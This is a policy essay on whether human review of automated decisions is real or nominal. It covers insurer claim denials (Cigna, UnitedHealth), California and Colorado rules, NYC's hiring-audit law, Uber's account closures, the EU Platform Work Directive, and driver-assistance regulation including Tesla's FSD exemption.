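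Cigna calls ProPublica's reporting a gross mischaracterization. It describes PxDx as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost services, with no algorithms or AI, and says it automatically pays 94% of these claims. Cigna says the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that the treating doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says the savings go to its clients. A physician individually reviews claims with mismatched codes, at most 50 at a time, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

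Some of Cigna's defense is persuasive. If the 94% also held in early 2022, the software paid about 4.7 million claims in those two months without making anyone wait. But no doctor can open and read a file in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna's statement gives no other figure. It also matters little whether PxDx counts as an algorithm, because a simple list of codes, together with monthly scorecards showing medical directors how fast they had cleared their cases, was enough to make sign-off nominal.

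Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, partly because Cigna's terms called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed their claims for the denied benefits but allowed them to refile (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

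The case has moved slowly since then. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides are sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The California court has scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth's predictions

The case against UnitedHealth raises a subtler problem, which is that software can influence a denial even if a doctor makes it. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for Medicare Advantage patients who move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. nH Predict compares each patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long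 the patient will stay.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, aged 91. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in place of doctors' judgment.

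UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. They refer any case they can't approve to one of about 122 physicians, who decides it individually, without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review her stay.

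On paper, this arrangement favors escalation to a physician. But a tool that helps set the review date also influences when a stay is questioned. If coordinators really had to stay within 1% of the prediction, they had a strong reason to refer a patient's file around her predicted discharge date. Even a physician who judged the file carefully would then be doing so on a day largely determined by the software.

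The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, so almost nothing can be concluded about the other 99,800. Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are more informative. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients or providers appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. At least 300,000 denials, or nearly one in ten, were overturned on appeal, although new documents may explain some of the reversals.

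A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and its software, nH Predict, in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase alone can't show which of them caused it.

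The court's March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians, what savings the company expected, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators, but not the source code. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the plaintiffs' theory that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

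The surviving claims against UnitedHealth concern a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs suing Cigna also rely on that company's own terms. Neither group of plaintiffs is enforcing a law that requires human oversight. An insurer could therefore weaken future lawsuits of this kind by deleting the promise, unless a statute also required a doctor to decide.

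### What California now requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which has applied since January 2025, lets an insurer's staff or software approve a request. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a clinician competent in the relevant field may do. The bill as first introduced, the California Legislature's *SB1120*, would have required a doctor to supervise AI tools used for approvals as well as denials.

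The law also specifies what the clinician has to consider, which makes it much harder to satisfy with a batch signature.

| Requirement in SB 1120 | Cigna's batches, as ProPublica described them |
|---|---|
| A competent clinician makes the denial | A doctor signed it |
| The clinician considers the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances | The doctor didn't open the file |
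| The software uses the patient's clinical information, not solely a group dataset | The software compared two codes |
| The treating doctor receives the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible | One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months; calls about 1% of them would have been 1,210 calls |
| Regulators can inspect the software | Reporters had to obtain internal records |

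The law also covers reviews after treatment, so an insurer can't defend a system like PxDx by saying that the patient has already had her test. The regulator must check compliance in its periodic on-site surveys of health plans and may impose a penalty for each failure. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. The California Department of Insurance applies matching rules to the insurers it supervises, and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) adds that the tools must comply with federal rules against discrimination.

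The statute leaves some room for evasion. It sets no minimum time for a review. Its ban on relying "solely" on a group dataset might not stop a tool like nH Predict, which starts from a patient's own details and compares her with millions of others. An insurer might also call a mismatch between two codes a billing error, which is an administrative matter, and deny the claim without a doctor's review.

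The sensible reading of the ban on delay is that software may hold a doubtful request for a doctor if the doctor decides within the statute's deadlines, usually five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. Holding a request does delay it in the ordinary sense, but if the ban covered that delay, software could never refer a request to a doctor.

Washington, Texas and Arizona also have laws that bar AI alone from denying a request on grounds of medical necessity, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. If those laws require no more than the post describes, a doctor would satisfy them just by clicking to approve a denial, as would be true under a literal reading of the GDPR.

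### Where federal law takes over

State rules don't apply to many of the patients they seem to cover. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally stops states from applying their insurance laws to employers that pay claims themselves. Cigna says the savings from its PxDx system go to clients such as employers, so California's SB 1120 may not apply to much of the system's work. State rules also largely don't apply to Medicare Advantage. In the UnitedHealth case, the court held that federal Medicare law preempted most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims and allowed only the contract claims to proceed.

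The federal government has also opposed state AI laws more broadly. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but an insurer facing a penalty may hope that a federal lawsuit will overturn the statute.

### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a pilot called WISeR in six states, including all three that Artificer Health lists. The pilot runs through 2031 and covers services that CMS considers of low value or prone to fraud or waste. In each state, a technology company handles the prior authorization requests and uses AI to evaluate them. According to the digital rights group EFF, CMS says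 that a qualified clinician must review every denial.

The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare. If a provider skips prior authorization, the company reviews the claim before payment. Under CMS's payment rules, it may receive a fee when that review ends in a denial. CMS believes this won't encourage denials. The agency monitors denials, adjusts payments for quality, and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the pilot, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

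The incentive is still stronger than CMS suggests. Suppose a company earns 10% of the saving when a $2,000 procedure is denied, and a doctor's ten-minute review costs it $25 (these figures are invented). The company can easily afford the review, but it loses $200 whenever the doctor decides that Medicare should pay. Such a company has more reason to hire doctors who seldom disagree with the software than to hurry their reviews.

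Early figures from Texas suggest that physicians were doing more than signing off on denials. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the Washington Post, reports that about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians approved about 58% of the requests that the first stage had held back, whereas people who merely signed would have approved almost none. The figures also suggest that the first stage was holding back far too many good requests. However, they cover only the first months in one state, and new paperwork may account for part of the increase.

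Those referrals made patients wait. According to Senator Cantwell's office, answers at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days on average during the pilot, compared with one day for urgent requests and three for routine ones before it. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for spinal injections in April. A system that refers cases to doctors needs enough doctors to review them, and a company that earns nothing from an approval has little reason to hire them.

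CMS planned to start exempting physicians with high approval rates from prior authorization in July, according to RISE's *New report*. This would reduce the number of requests to review by selecting trusted doctors rather than clear cases. EFF is suing for records about the AI systems. A finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, could lead to the pilot's repeal.

### The price of a denial

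The newer laws could change an insurer's choice by making denials more expensive to review. If a doctor's time costs an illustrative $150 an hour, a 1.2-second signature costs five cents and a ten-minute review costs $25. For 300,000 denials, that comes to $15,000 for signatures and $7.5 million for ten-minute reviews.

A regulator that can fine an insurer for each failure has a powerful tool against a practice that depends on volume. If every unread file counted as a failure, a penalty of $100 per file would total $30 million. Even if regulators detected only one failure in twenty, a penalty of about $500 per file would make real review cheaper than risking the fine. SB 1120 makes such penalties optional and sets no amount, so the deterrent depends on regulators requesting the time stamps and acting on what they find.

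Insurers could avoid the cost of ten-minute reviews by having software summarise the patient's file. A doctor could then read the summary for a minute before signing, at a cost of $2.50. The insurer would argue that the doctor had considered the patient's individual circumstances. That may be true if the summary is good, but no one can tell from a time stamp what the summary left out.

The rule gives insurers a reason to use systems that approve clear cases and escalate the rest. If an insurer receives 100,000 requests and its software can approve 90,000 of them, only the other 10,000 need to be escalated.

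| Arrangement | Requests a doctor properly reads | Cost of doctors' time | Lawful under SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves and denies | 0 | $0 | No |
| Software approves, doctor signs the rest in 1.2 seconds each | 0 | $500 | No |
| Software approves, doctor reads the rest | 10,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Doctor reads every request | 100,000 | $2.5 million | Yes |

The cheapest lawful arrangement is for software to refer possible denials to a doctor, and insurers can't legally use a fully autonomous system instead. This protects systems that defer to doctors from autonomous competitors more strongly than anything in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which lets software send refusals by default. It also costs a tenth as much as requiring a doctor to review every request.

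Insurers can save further by approving more claims without review. If four in ten reviews end in a denial, a $25 review saves money only on claims above about $63. If a review costs $300, the threshold rises to $750, and the insurer saves money by paying smaller claims without review. Patients who need cheap tests benefit, but employers who pay their workers' claims may consider it wasteful.

Because the rule applies only to denials, doubtful approvals go through without review. One vendor's software might send the reviewing doctor a finished denial letter, while another's might send the treating doctor's notes with the unclear point marked and no recommendation, and the rule treats both the same. A finished letter is faster to sign, so an insurer will prefer the software that produces one unless auditors check more than the signature. Auditors could start by checking how often the insurer's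 doctors approve cases that the software did not approve itself.

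## Hiring and platform work

California bars health insurers from letting software deny a request on medical grounds without a doctor, but several rules on hiring and platform work apply only when no person really decides. An employer can avoid duties under these rules to audit its software, or to tell applicants about it, by pointing to a recruiter who takes part in the decision. How much the recruiter must do depends on how the rule defines taking part and on whether anyone checks.

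### New York City's audit law

The best-known American example is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

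The audit compares selection rates between groups of applicants. Suppose the retailer from the earlier example receives applications from 6,000 men and 4,000 women, and its software shortlists 330 of the men (5.5%) and 170 of the women (4.25%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 0.77. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The retailer must publish the ratio, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires nothing further when an audit finds a disparity. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. Because nobody has to read the applications, the audit won't find the applicant whose forklift licence the software couldn't read.

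The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In 2023 the city narrowed this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

Small changes on paper can therefore exempt a tool from the law. If the retailer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the recruiter's reading of the CV 35% and the applicant's availability 25%, the law applies. If it moves five points from the score to the recruiter's reading, the law no longer applies, regardless of how long the recruiter spends on each CV. These weights would be fictional for most of the 9,500 rejected applicants, who were rejected on the score alone without a recruiter reading their CVs. An inspector who saw the workflow could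 point this out, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to tell anyone if they conclude that it doesn't.

### Eighteen audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the documents the law requires at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites another count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

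These figures suggest that many employers are breaking the law, but they don't prove it. An employer that published nothing might not use such software, might use it but have concluded that its recruiters' judgement counts for more, or might be breaking the law. Someone looking at its website can't tell which, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits that were found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the published audits probably aren't representative, because an employer with a ratio below 0.8 had a good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law didn't cover it.

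The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

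According to the comptroller's statement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers disclosed nothing, and applicants often didn't know that software had screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

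The penalties could be substantial if the city looked harder for violations. An employer owes up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. A 20-day hiring round without an audit would cost the retailer at most $29,000. Each missing notice is also a violation, so 10,000 missing notices could lead to $5 million in penalties even at $500 each.

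None of this helps a vendor whose software refers doubtful applicants to a recruiter. If the software rejects 8,000 people by itself and holds back 1,500 for a recruiter to read, the retailer using it still needs an audit because of the 8,000. A competitor could sell software that ranks everyone and advise its customers to record that the recruiter's opinion carries more weight. A retailer that followed this advice would, on paper, have more human judgement and fewer duties than the first.

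### What Uber's reviewers did

In Europe, drivers' lawsuits have led courts to examine what human reviewers actually do. Uber accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, informing them by message through its app. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, records that there was no personal contact and the drivers lost significant income. Uber described the closures as final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

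Uber's software had flagged patterns in the drivers' trips as possible signs of fraud. The company argued that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply because people had then made the decisions. It said that employees on a specialist risk team examined the signals, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases against Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola. It found that Uber's human reviews before closing drivers' accounts were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the drivers' lawyers practises). Uber hadn't shown what its reviewers knew or what qualified them to judge a case, and nobody had talked to the drivers before deciding. The court therefore treated the closures as solely automated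 decisions.

A driver accused of taking a suspicious detour may have a simple explanation, such as a closed road, but two reviewers who see only the flag and the route can't learn it.

The ruling also depended on who had to produce evidence. Drivers could describe the messages they received but not what happened in the risk team's office. Uber could have produced training records, case notes and examples of drivers whom its staff had cleared. When a company claims that people made the decisions and it holds the records that would prove this, a court can reasonably count thin evidence against it.

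Ola's case involved smaller decisions. In 2021 the lower court found that one of Ola's practices, automatic deductions from drivers' earnings, was an automated decision. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer believed this was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. The appeal court also found automated decisions in how the platforms assigned rides, set prices and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

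Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records that the companies couldn't withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets either. Uber then failed to give two of the drivers the information the court had ordered. In October 2023 a judge ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). At the reviewer's wage used earlier, half an hour with a file and a phone call to the driver costs €20, so the penalty would have paid for 29,200 proper reviews. But the penalty was for disobeying the order, not for the symbolic reviews, and it came years after the drivers had lost their accounts.

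### A human being must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 leaves less room for this dispute. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work this way. The Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exceptions for contract or consent. The Directive's protections against automated management also cover people who are genuinely self-employed.

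A platform must give the worker written reasons for such a decision no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can demand a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The Directive requires the people who oversee the software to have competence, training and the authority to override it. It also protects them against dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for overriding the software. This would help reviewers in the position of the Polish job-centre advisers. If an employer punished a reviewer for clearing too many drivers, she would have a legal claim, which would also give a regulator evidence about the employer's reviews.

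Because the Directive sets no minimum review time, a platform could still have an employee click to approve every account closure and call that employee the decision-maker. If its software flagged 2,000 drivers for closure each year, ten-second clicks would cost about €220 in staff time at €40 an hour, and half-hour reviews would cost €40,000. With a one-in-twenty chance of detection, the fine would have to be about €800,000 for real reviews to make financial sense. The written reasons make clicking riskier, because a driver who receives a generic explanation has something specific to challenge.

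Software that closes accounts by itself is unlawful under this rule, so a platform has to buy software that passes suspected fraud to a person. Like California's insurance law, the rule protects designs that prefer to escalate decisions to people. Its drawback is that platforms need someone on duty at all hours to handle urgent dangers. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver is drunk, for example, software can't suspend the driver by itself. A large platform can afford night staff, but a small one might have to share them with other platforms.

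The protection doesn't exist yet in most of the EU. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and only four did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as three of the four. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, judging by the topics listed with Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the other governments were debating legislation at that point, and some hadn't got that far.

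The European Commission has urged the 23 countries that have not yet adopted the EU's directive on platform work to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take these countries to court, but a driver generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it. Drivers in these countries therefore still depend mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and on existing national law.

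### California and Colorado

On 1 January 2027, American employers will face two new sets of rules that define human involvement differently. California's rules apply when software substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million.

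The ten-second clerk fails this test, and so does a recruiter who sees only the shortlist, at least for rejected applicants. A retailer that wants to avoid the rules entirely would need a recruiter to read all 10,000 applications, which would cost about €67,000 at the earlier rates. The duties it would avoid are fairly light. It must notify applicants in advance and explain on request how the software reached its result. Businesses must usually also offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it. Hiring software is exempt from this last requirement if it only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

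A retailer that qualifies for the exemption has little reason to pay for a real review or to fake one, because it can automate openly at low cost. Applicants get a notice, but those who are rejected may have no right to a review.

Unlike California, Colorado has no blanket exclusion for systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect, and covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision in fields such as employment, lending and insurance. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring someone. An employer might still argue that its software had no material influence if a recruiter studied every file and reached an independent judgement.

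Colorado's employment provisions cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a driver whom a platform treats as self-employed probably can't rely on them.

### Who has to prove influence

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed a presumption that a software score materially influenced the decision on an applicant if the recruiter saw the score and the decision agreed with it. The same presumption would apply if the software selected what the recruiter saw. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

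Businesses object that agreement doesn't prove influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption "penalizes accuracy" and removes the incentive to have people review decisions. The claim about accuracy is partly right. If a recruiter and a program each judge 95% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 90% of applicants even if the recruiter never sees the program's score. If the recruiter did see the score, the presumption would apply in all of those cases, including the ones where the score didn't change the decision.

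The argument about incentives is weaker, because an employer can rebut the presumption. The revised draft of 6 October kept the presumption but, as Crenshaw acknowledges, allows evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Employers who can document a real review therefore still benefit from it legally. The presumption disadvantages employers who review carefully but keep poor records, and the law firm Seyfarth warns that they may need to preserve evidence of independent judgement.

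SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked the state to recognise that software doesn't materially influence a decision merely by sorting cases for human review. If the final rules adopted this, the law might not cover the 1,500 doubtful applicants whom the retailer's software passed to a recruiter, though it would still cover the 8,000 the software rejected on its own. Employers would then have a reason to escalate more cases, but also to label nearly everything "sorted for review" and rush the reviewer. The exclusion would therefore work only if the state checked the review too.

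### The second look in Colorado

After an adverse decision, the employer must explain the software's role within 30 days and, on request, offer "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant evidence and may not "default to the system output". This last condition makes automation bias a legal defect in the review, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

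The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires the human reviewer to be independent of the original decision where feasible, free from steering by senior management and protected from retaliation. No automated decision-making software may assist in the review. The employer must pause the adverse outcome where possible and must answer within 45 days.

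The draft could work well for the applicant with the photographed forklift licence. The notice would have to give the specific reason for her rejection, so she would learn that the software had found no licence. Because the rejection was made without important information, the draft would call for a reviewer to look at her evidence instead of only confirming that the program ran correctly. If one in twenty of the 9,500 rejected applicants asked for a ten-minute review, the retailer would pay about €3,200.

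The retailer's hiring round lasts 20 working days, so the answer to a request for review may arrive after someone else has taken the job. The draft defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, which gives the employer an argument for refusing a late request. In the draft's example of a shopper refused a store credit card, the reviewer may simply confirm that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was too low, without looking at any other evidence. The reviewer then hasn't considered whether the shopper would repay.

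According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, so enforcement may be light at first. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law. Six weeks later, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the date compliance begins.

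### What an inspector can see

The Colorado draft requires employers to record who conducted each review and when, what authority and training the reviewer had, what evidence was available, and whether and why the reviewer changed the output. A regulator or court can examine all of these records, though any of them can be misleading.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
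| Log of files opened | A reviewer who never opened the CV or trip record | A reviewer who opened it without reading it |
| Time per case | A review too short to be real | A screen left open during lunch |
| Override rate | A reviewer who almost never disagrees | Whether the software was right in those cases |
| Authority and treatment of reviewers | Targets or punishments that discourage overrides | Deference by a reviewer who was free to disagree |

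A time stamp can rule out a real review but can't prove one. The log of opened files helps show that a review was real, particularly if it records that the reviewer looked at something the software hadn't used or contacted the person concerned.

A low override rate can mean either that the software is very good or that the reviewers are deferring to it, so an inspector needs a second measurement to tell which. If reviewers at a platform like Uber confirmed 1,980 of 2,000 proposed account closures, an inspector could draw 200 of the confirmed cases at random and have independent reviewers spend half an hour on each, without seeing the software's recommendation, for about €4,000. If the independent reviewers would have cleared only two drivers, the low override rate was probably justified, but if they would have cleared 40, about one in five closures was doubtful and the original reviewers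 missed nearly all of them.

Reviewers' authority is harder to assess by sampling, so an inspector would have to interview reviewers and compare how managers treated those who often disagreed with the software and those who rarely did. Pay and performance targets are relevant too. Two reviewers may have the same powers under their contracts, but only one may have to explain every override at a weekly meeting.

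Employers can also create better evidence by having recruiters record a judgement before they see the software's score. Under one of the two standards in Colorado's August notice, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter did this. The October draft uses the other standard but still allows contemporaneous evidence, so such a record should remain useful. Recording these judgements for a random 200 applications in the retailer's hiring round, at ten minutes each, would cost about €1,300. Suppose recruiters would reject 80% of the applicants whom the software rejects if they judged the files first, but 98% if they saw the score first. The difference of 18 percentage points is an estimate of how much the software changes their decisions.

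## Confirmation enforced before the act: driver assistance and online payments

Rules on driver assistance and online payments can stop a product from acting until a person takes a required step. Under the original UN rules on driver assistance, a car couldn't change lanes until its driver had started or confirmed the change. European banks generally may not release a large online payment until the customer proves their identity. In hiring, by contrast, an employer can claim afterwards that a recruiter made a decision, and an inspector then has to find out whether that is true.

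In both driver assistance and online payments, the customer confirms the action. Leaving her out saves the seller no wages, but it can make the product more pleasant to use. She also suffers if she gets it wrong, unlike the bank clerk who spends ten seconds on a decision.

### Approval before sale

A carmaker can't sell a driver-assistance system in Europe until a national authority has approved it. The authority examines the design and tests sample cars, and its approval covers every identical car. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval.

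*UN Regulation No 171*, which took effect in September 2024, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches under a driver's supervision. According to UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules, drivers remain responsible for the car at all times and must "permanently monitor" both their surroundings and the system.

The car has to check that the driver is paying attention. The original text requires a warning if the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road for about five seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 180 metres in that time. The warnings become more urgent, and if the driver still doesn't react, the car stops itself. A driver who repeatedly fails to respond cannot use the system for the rest of the trip.

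The regulation also distinguishes between ways of starting a manoeuvre such as a lane change. The driver can start it with the indicator. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the driver is in the loop, because the system proposes the change and the car stays in its lane unless the driver confirms. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the driver is on the loop and has a few seconds to stop the car from changing lanes by itself.

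Confirmation can take very little effort. Since 2023, some BMWs in Germany have suggested lane changes on the motorway and carried them out once the driver looks at the wing mirror, which an attentive driver would do anyway. This also prevents a distracted driver from confirming by pressing a button out of habit.

### Who asked for looser limits

The first version of Regulation 171 did not allow system-initiated manoeuvres, although industry had asked for them before the regulation existed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*, a database record of the negotiations, lists a December 2023 proposal from "EME", which is E-Mobility Europe (formerly AVERE), an association of electric-vehicle companies whose members include Tesla. The association also provided the secretary of the task force that drafted the regulation, according to Bocharov and Van Impe's *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation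 on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (2024). A secretary helps organise the drafting, but only governments vote.

By September 2024, the British government had submitted its own proposal on system-initiated manoeuvres and joined Japan in proposing a compromise on when a car should lock out an inattentive driver. The first relaxation of the rules followed within months. GlobalAutoRegs (2024) describes amendments that let systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip requests to put hands back on the wheel. The amendments took effect in September 2025 and allow these manoeuvres on motorways.

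In early 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft that extends both hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the draft's stricter driver monitoring but warned that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The distinction matters because the driver of an assisted car is still responsible for watching the road, even when the car no longer needs the driver's permission to start a manoeuvre.

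The evidence behind these changes is hard to assess. In mid-2025 the task force discussed studies by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and survey responses, including some from the FIA Foundation, a road-safety charity. Governments had already adopted the first relaxation by then, so this material could only inform the next one. An April 2026 proposal would state in the regulation's introduction that its rules reflect current technology and need continuous review based on data (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). That is a reasonable way to regulate a changing product, but it means that drivers on public roads produce much of the evidence.

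### Tesla's exemption

EU law allows an authority to exempt new technology that existing rules don't accommodate. Tesla sought such exemptions for its most advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, rather than wait for the UN text to cover it. According to Briefly's *Tesla says Europe could finally get FSD in 2026*, the requests covered features such as hands-off lane changes that the system starts itself. Tesla argued that adapting these features to the existing rules would compromise safety and performance.

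The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after more than 1.6 million kilometres of tests on public roads (EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026)). RDW's explanation is that the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver must be ready to take over immediately, as Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reports. By October, seven EU countries had cleared the system, according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*

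Approval for the whole EU requires a vote by a committee of national governments. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group that campaigns for safer roads, objects that this committee meets in private. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that after a positive vote, the Commission would also have to take steps to adapt the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. A maker that gets an exemption can therefore also start a change to the rule it was exempted from.

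Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its checks and objected to a bill of 365,000 euros (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). Spread over 10,000 cars, the bill would be 36.50 euros per car, so delay probably mattered more to Tesla than the fee. In June, Reuters also reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data, according to ETSC.

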